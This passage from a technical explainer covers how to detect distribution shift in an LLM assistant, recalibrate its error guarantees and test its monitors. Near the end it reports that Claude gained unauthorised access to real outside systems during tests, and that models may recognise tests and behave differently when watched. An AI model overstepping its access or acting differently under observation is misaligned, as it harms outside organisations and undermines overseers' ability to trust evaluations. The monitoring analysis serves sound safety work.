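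The method needs one weight per subject instead of one per question, so it avoids the problem of separating groups in hundreds of dimensions. However, it assumes that new questions within a subject are exchangeable with the old ones, and it has no weight for a subject missing from the calibration set. The operator also has to generate new calibration answers after each round of training.

| Method | Data from the new traffic | Main assumption | Coverage after the shift, target 90% |
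|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A batch of unlabelled questions | Questions with similar embeddings have similar scores | Median higher than without weights for all 16 models |
| Hu and colleagues | A stream of unlabelled questions and answers | The truth of each answer is stable, and old data cover the new | 89–90% in simulated shifts |
| Zhou and Cheng | A batch of unlabelled questions | Same subjects, exchangeable within each | Close to the target |

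The subject-level correction seems the safest choice for the assistant if the operator knows the topics and has labels for each. None of the three corrections can handle the hospital's questions or the regulator's new doses.

### Learning from each miss

Where labels do arrive after each answer, adaptive conformal inference offers a guarantee that needs no weights. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in 2021. It starts with the permitted miss rate α and adjusts a working level after every answer:

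next level = current level + γ × (α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the prediction set lacked the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers the level by 0.018, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.002.

Opoku and Banahene prove the long-run bound for a version of this rule. After T labelled answers, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

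(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of questions, even one that an attacker chooses. In the example, the difference is at most 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 labels and 0.46 after 10,000. At 50 labels a day, collecting the first 1,000 takes 20 days.

The rule guarantees coverage only on average, so it doesn't protect the next answer. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every answer and can't miss, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. A system that repeatedly produced nine sets containing every answer and then one empty set would also have 90% coverage. The rule can also hide poor coverage for one group. If the hospital sends 5% of the questions and every set for them misses, overall coverage still reaches 90% once coverage on the other questions rises to 94.7%.

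In the artificial streams that Opoku and Banahene tested, long-run coverage was about 90%, but the miss rate reached nearly 20% in the worst stretch of 120 answers. On MMLU, the method met its target, but the risk was so high that the system would have withheld or escalated at least 99.9% of the answers.

Their method, PromptShift-CRC, combines this rule with weights that favour past prompts similar to the current one. They expected the weights to help, but found that nearly all the improvement came from the update. In the artificial streams, the miss rate in the 150 steps after a shift was 9.0% with both parts and 21.4% without the update. The plain rule with a short calibration window had a miss rate of 8.8%. In all settings, PromptShift-CRC stayed within 0.55 points of the plain rule at equal strictness. DtACI, which runs several step sizes at once, did as well or better in most settings.

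The weights are useful because an operator can't know in advance which window length will work best. The best window was short for the artificial streams and long for a stream of toxic prompts. With the weights, PromptShift-CRC always did better than the worst window. However, its measure of how much a prompt differs from past prompts was not a reliable alarm. In the toxic-prompt stream, the prompts that scored highest on this measure had fewer misses than the others.

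This appears to contradict Lin and colleagues, who used the same embedding model and also tested on MMLU. But Lin and colleagues compared weighting against no correction, while Opoku and Banahene added weights to a method that already learned from labels. In Opoku and Banahene's MMLU streams, the scores that set the threshold also hardly differed between subject areas, so there was little to correct. Together, the studies suggest that weights are worth trying when labels are missing but add little once labels arrive steadily.

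### When to reissue the guarantee

None of these repairs shows by itself that the assistant meets the 10% limit again. For that, the operator needs fresh labels. If the true error rate were 10% or more, the chance of 29 right answers in a row would be at most 0.9²⁹ = 4.7%. So if the operator labels 29 accepted answers and finds no error, they can reissue the guarantee with 95% confidence. With 28 answers the chance is 5.2%, which is just too high. Larger samples leave room for errors:

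| Errors found | Accepted answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 76 |
| 5 | 103 |

A sample of 29 answers is enough only if the assistant's true error rate is well below its limit. If the true rate is 8%, the assistant has a 9% chance of answering all 29 correctly. For the assistant to have an 80% chance of passing, the operator needs about 1,300 labels if the true rate is 8%, about 180 if it is 5%, and 61 if it is 2%.

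The operator has to fix the sample size in advance. If the true error rate is 10% and they keep drawing new samples of 29 until one is free of errors, the chance of passing within ten attempts is 38%. A betting test lets them check after every label instead. Suppose the wealth starts at 1, and each right answer multiplies it by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55, which keeps the expected wealth constant at an error rate of 10%. The operator can reissue the guarantee when the wealth reaches 20. This takes 62 labels if every answer is right, and each error adds about 13 more.

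The sample must be random, because the calculation assumes that each labelled answer has the same chance of being wrong as the answers the guarantee will cover. Reviewers who pick questions they can check quickly will probably pick easy ones. Taking at most one answer from each conversation avoids counting the same mistake, or the same success, several times. The operator also has to set the new threshold before drawing the sample, since a threshold chosen to fit those 29 answers would look better than it is.

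The labels must also date from after both the shift and the repair. Suppose the operator has 2,000 old labels with 160 errors and 100 new ones with 25 errors. Pooling them gives a Clopper-Pearson bound of about 9.9%, so the guarantee would appear to hold although a quarter of the new answers were wrong. While the guarantee is suspended, the operator can collect new labels by keeping the assistant running in the background. The gate marks which of the assistant's answers it would have returned, and people answer the users.

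A reissued guarantee covers only the traffic that the sample came from. If 5% of the accepted answers are to the hospital's questions, a random sample of 29 accepted answers has a 23% chance of including none of them. The operator can sample the hospital's answers separately, or keep sending its questions to people and exclude those questions from the guarantee.

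## Checking that the warnings work and saying what silence means

Before relying on a monitor, an operator can test it on failures whose start and size are known. The test uses recorded traffic, so it puts no user at risk:

1. Set aside quiet traffic that played no part in choosing the reference or the threshold. Replay it in its original order and count the streams that set off an alarm.
2. Insert a known failure at a known point, in several sizes. Hospital questions could make up 5%, 20% or 100% of the traffic, starting suddenly in some runs and gradually in others.
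3. Fix a deadline, such as 3,000 questions. For each run, record whether the alarm came too early, in time or not at all, and how long it took.
4. Report the results separately for each kind and size of failure.

| Failure | What to insert | Warning that should react |
|---|---|---|
| New group of users | Hospital questions | Embedding monitor, check on single questions |
| Different mix of topics | Twice as many drug-dose questions | Topic monitor, labelled sample |
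| Changed right answers | Old dose questions, marked by the new doses | Labelled sample only |
| Pressure from other speakers | Calibration questions after a conversation that agrees on a wrong answer | Second answer without the conversation |
| Unclear questions | Questions with an essential detail removed | Ambiguity detector |
| Broken monitor | Empty replies, timeouts and impossible scores | Count of missing readings |

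The operator should run every monitor on every row, including those where it is expected to fail. A score monitor that misses all the changed doses is working as designed, but anyone who reads its reports needs to know that it misses them.

A monitor's success rate can depend on which alarms the operator counts as failures. In Leong's benchmark of safety classifiers, the rate was 86.8%. It would have been 91.5% if false alarms on the control streams had not counted against the monitor, and 100% if alarms before the shift had not counted against it either.

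Average delays can mislead too, because they usually leave out the misses. In a simulation where 12% of the prompts were new, Leong's KS monitor took 1,421 prompts to detect a shift, but it detected only 55% of the shifts. Gradual changes also take longer to detect. The delay was 94 prompts when new prompts replaced the old ones over 50 prompts, and 210 when the replacement took 200.

The threshold has to be fixed before the test starts. Leong set the same monitor's threshold from three different collections of quiet streams and then gradually raised the share of new prompts to 20%. The monitor detected between 67% and 87% of these shifts, depending on the collection.

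A small test proves little about false alarms. One of Leong's monitors raised none on 40 quiet streams, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 8.8%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, an operator needs 59 quiet streams without an alarm. If each stream lasts a month, that takes almost five years of traffic. If each lasts a day, the test supports only a limit of 5% per day, which allows up to a 79% chance of a false alarm within a month. Replaying traffic can reveal a badly set threshold, but a long-term limit has to come from a proof such as the one behind the betting monitors.

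### Several monitors running together

Suppose the assistant has six monitors, which watch uncertainty scores, embeddings, topics, answer lengths, retrieved documents and labelled errors. Each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a month. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

If they are not independent, it can be anywhere from 5%, when all the false alarms coincide, to 30%, when they never do.

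The Bonferroni correction gives each monitor a limit of 5%/6, or 0.83%, and is valid however the monitors depend on each other. The Šidák correction, 1 − 0.95^(1/6), allows 0.85% but is proved for independent monitors. Monitors that watch the same questions are rarely independent, so the slightly higher limit isn't worth the risk.

The shares don't have to be equal. An operator could give the labelled sample 2.5% and each of the other five monitors 0.5%, because only the labelled sample measures errors directly. Betting monitors can also share one alarm. If each of the six starts with a wealth of 1/6 and the alarm sounds when their total wealth reaches 20, the false-alarm limit is still 5%, and moderate evidence from several monitors adds up. This requires every bet to be fair given all past data from all six monitors.

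Each additional monitor uses up part of the allowed false-alarm rate, so it should detect something the others miss. In Leong's test with attacks on DeBERTa, a third comparison classifier caught nothing that the first two had missed. The second had caught only two more attacks than the first alone, and Leong had not made the thresholds stricter to account for the added classifier, so the gain at a fixed false-alarm rate may be even smaller. Sounding the alarm only when two monitors agree would reduce false alarms, but no alarm would sound when only the labelled sample detects the new drug doses.

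### When a monitor returns nothing

Leong also found that one monitor can fail without any error message. The monitor asks a language model to rate a prompt's risk from 0 to 1 and reply with only the number. Reasoning models first generate hidden text, which counts towards the reply's token limit. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro used all 16 on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. With a limit of 500, they returned valid scores for 99% to 100% of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

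Leong's software scored an empty reply as 1, the highest risk. As a result, 12 of 31 models in a first screening seemed to rate even harmless prompts as extremely dangerous, and Leong initially suspected that their training was the cause. If the software had scored empty replies as the lowest risk instead, it would have let every harmful prompt through.

A test on ordinary traffic might not reveal the fault. With simple, harmless prompts, half of o3's replies were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but with harmful prompts that carried an attack suffix, the limit had to be 117 tokens for half to be valid. According to Leong's fitted curves, a limit of 60 tokens would produce a score for about 92% of the harmless prompts but only 6% of the attacks. The attack prompts were also longer, so the experiment doesn't show whether length or harmful content caused the difference.

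A higher token limit doesn't always help. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts, even with a limit of at least 200 tokens. These models all date from 2025, so operators should repeat the test on the judge they use.

The safe way to treat missing readings follows from a short calculation. Suppose a judge model should mark 1,000 answers, but returns valid marks for only 940 and finds 56 of those wrong:

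| Treatment of the 60 missing marks | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as right | 5.6% |
| Leave them out | 6.0% |
| Count them as wrong | 11.6% |

Leaving out the missing answers assumes that they resemble the rest, and the o3 result shows how wrong that assumption can be. Only the last row gives an upper limit that holds whatever the missing answers were like. A missing reading therefore has to count as a failure. If the gate has no score for an answer, the assistant should decline the question, and if a monitor stops reporting, the operator should treat that as an alarm.

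The software also has to check that each reading is a possible value. Leong's stored scores should have been between 0 and 1, but they included a 5 and a 1,945. An operator can catch many such faults by sending a few planted questions known to set off each check every day.

### Most alarms may be false

Even a working monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the failures it looks for are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is misaligned, and the monitor has the 45% recall that Feng and colleagues measured at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 conversations:

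| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 45 | 55 |
| Acceptable | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,044 alarms, 45 (4.3%) are real. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes 87 hours, or almost two hours for every real case. The share of real alarms could be even lower, because the 1% false-alarm rate applies to familiar conversations, and unfamiliar harmless ones set off more alarms.

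For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.045%. A stricter threshold would lower the rate but also miss more misaligned conversations. A second check on the flagged conversations is often more practical. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, about 40 real cases and 50 false ones remain. The second check has to use different evidence from the first, or it will repeat the first check's mistakes.

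Here, the chance that a conversation is misaligned falls only from 1 in 1,000 before the check to about 1 in 1,800 if the monitor doesn't flag it.

### How people respond to warnings

A correct warning helps only if people act on it sensibly. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, only some kinds of uncertainty information helped people rely on AI appropriately.

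*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 192 people in the United States, all with a degree and none with a medical job. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of AI responses, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could also follow links in the responses or search the web. The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four groups. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw one score for the whole response, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and the fourth saw colours that marked uncertain words.

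| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Marked words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Marked words made people more likely to agree with the AI (odds ratio 1.62), although they were meant to encourage caution. The single score and the scores for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers by 0.23 and 0.40 standard deviations, respectively. Participants in every group accepted about half of the AI's wrong answers.

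The scores for each step also reduced checking. People in that group clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because Villavicencio and colleagues elsewhere report that the same group's click rate was 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. They suggest that a clear display of the argument may have made outside checks seem unnecessary.

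Accuracy may have been poor partly because the AI's uncertainty scores were often too low when it was wrong. The three displays also estimated uncertainty in different ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of score quality. It didn't test warnings that a question is unfamiliar, and people may respond to those differently.

An operator can test a warning's wording by showing users different versions at random and counting how many wrong answers they accept and how many right ones they reject. Detecting a drop in the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50% to 40% takes about 390 wrong answers per version, and more if the same person sees several of those answers.

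### Why silence is weak evidence

A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm limit rarely raises an alarm when nothing has changed, but the limit doesn't determine how often the test raises one after a real change. An alarm that ignored the traffic and went off at random in 5% of months would meet the same limit.

How much an operator can learn from silence depends on the miss rate. If s is the chance of a harmful shift before the month begins, m the chance that the monitor misses it and f the false-alarm rate, then

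chance of a harmful shift after a month of silence = s × m / (s × m + (1 − s) × (1 − f))

With s = 10% and f = 5%:

| Harmful shifts that the monitor detects | Chance of a harmful shift after silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 48% | 5.7% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The first row describes both the random device and a score monitor faced with changed drug doses. The second row uses the detection rate of Amoukou and colleagues' label-free monitor on census data. The operator can estimate the detection rate from the acceptance test, but only for the kinds of shift the test included.

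Fresh labels support a stronger statement than the absence of an alarm does. If people check 1,500 randomly chosen accepted answers from a month and find 105 wrong, the Clopper-Pearson bound shows with 95% confidence that at most 8.2% of that month's accepted answers were wrong. This bound holds whether or not a monitor raised an alarm.

### A test that limits the error when it passes

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, describe a kind of test for which silence does limit the error. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the new source. It then either rejects the new source or accepts it and returns a classifier. The definition makes two demands:

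- The chance that the algorithm accepts and returns a classifier with an error above ε on the new data is at most δ.
- If the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

An ordinary drift test meets only a version of the second requirement. The first requirement holds without any assumption about how the new inputs are distributed, but the algorithm may still reject a harmless shift.

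Such a test can compare moments, which are averages of products of features, such as length × number of drug names. If the moments of the new inputs differ too much from those of the training inputs, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies by its sign. This works if two simple polynomials closely bracket the true rule from above and below. The squared gap between them is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, a gap that is small on the training data is also small on the new data.

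The results cover only simple classifiers, including halfspaces (which compare a weighted sum of features with a cutoff), intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and shallow logical formulas. The training inputs must also follow a known, regular distribution, such as a Gaussian or independent fair coin flips. Klivans and colleagues prove that for some other classes of classifier, any such algorithm needs time exponential in the number of features, even though ordinary learning is faster.

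A language model is not one of these classifiers, and the test would take too much computation anyway. For embeddings with 768 numbers, comparing all moments up to degree four would require computing about 14.7 billion averages.

The guarantee can weaken when the correct answers change. The error limit is ε only if one rule in the class fits both the old and the new labels perfectly. Otherwise, the limit also grows with λ, the smallest combined error that any single rule in the class makes on the old and new data. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. If a regulator changes the drug doses, λ rises, and the operator can't measure it without new labels.

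### What silence meant at Anthropic

When a search finds nothing, it can be because the search missed the relevant records, as happened at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. A fourth was later found in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the scan had missed.

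Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The wider search is much better evidence than the first scan, because it covered far more material and found all four known incidents. But that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a search that detects only 47% of such incidents. Even 47% may be too high, since Anthropic knew about all four when it widened the search. Planting a few hundred artificial incidents would give a much better estimate of the detection rate.

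The same question arises for Anthropic's overall assessment of its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied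 only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the methods themselves.

Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't measure how often the company's methods miss a problem. Measuring that requires testing the methods on deliberately planted failures or having access to the underlying records.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much more access to internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold gives an early warning only if measurements can detect when a model reaches it.

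### Wording for a warning and for a quiet month

A warning should state what is unusual, what no longer holds and what the reader should do. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. If the assistant returns an answer to an unfamiliar question, the warning could therefore read:

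> I'm not sure this answer is right. Your question is unlike the ones used to test this assistant, so the usual limit of 10% wrong answers doesn't apply. I recommend checking the dose in the current official guideline before you use it.

A report of no alarm should include what the monitors can miss, along with the results from fresh labels. With invented figures for one month, it could read:

> The monitors raised no alarm in November, but that does not show that nothing changed. In tests, the score monitor detected 19 of 20 shifts that affected one question in five, but only 6 of 20 that affected one question in twenty. It can't detect when the right answer to a question has changed. The assistant declined the 0.5% of questions with missing scores. People checked 1,500 randomly chosen answers and found 105 wrong. With 95% confidence, at most 8.2% of the answers returned in November were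 wrong. Nine of the 75 answers to hospital questions in this sample were wrong, so the error rate for such questions could be as high as 20%.
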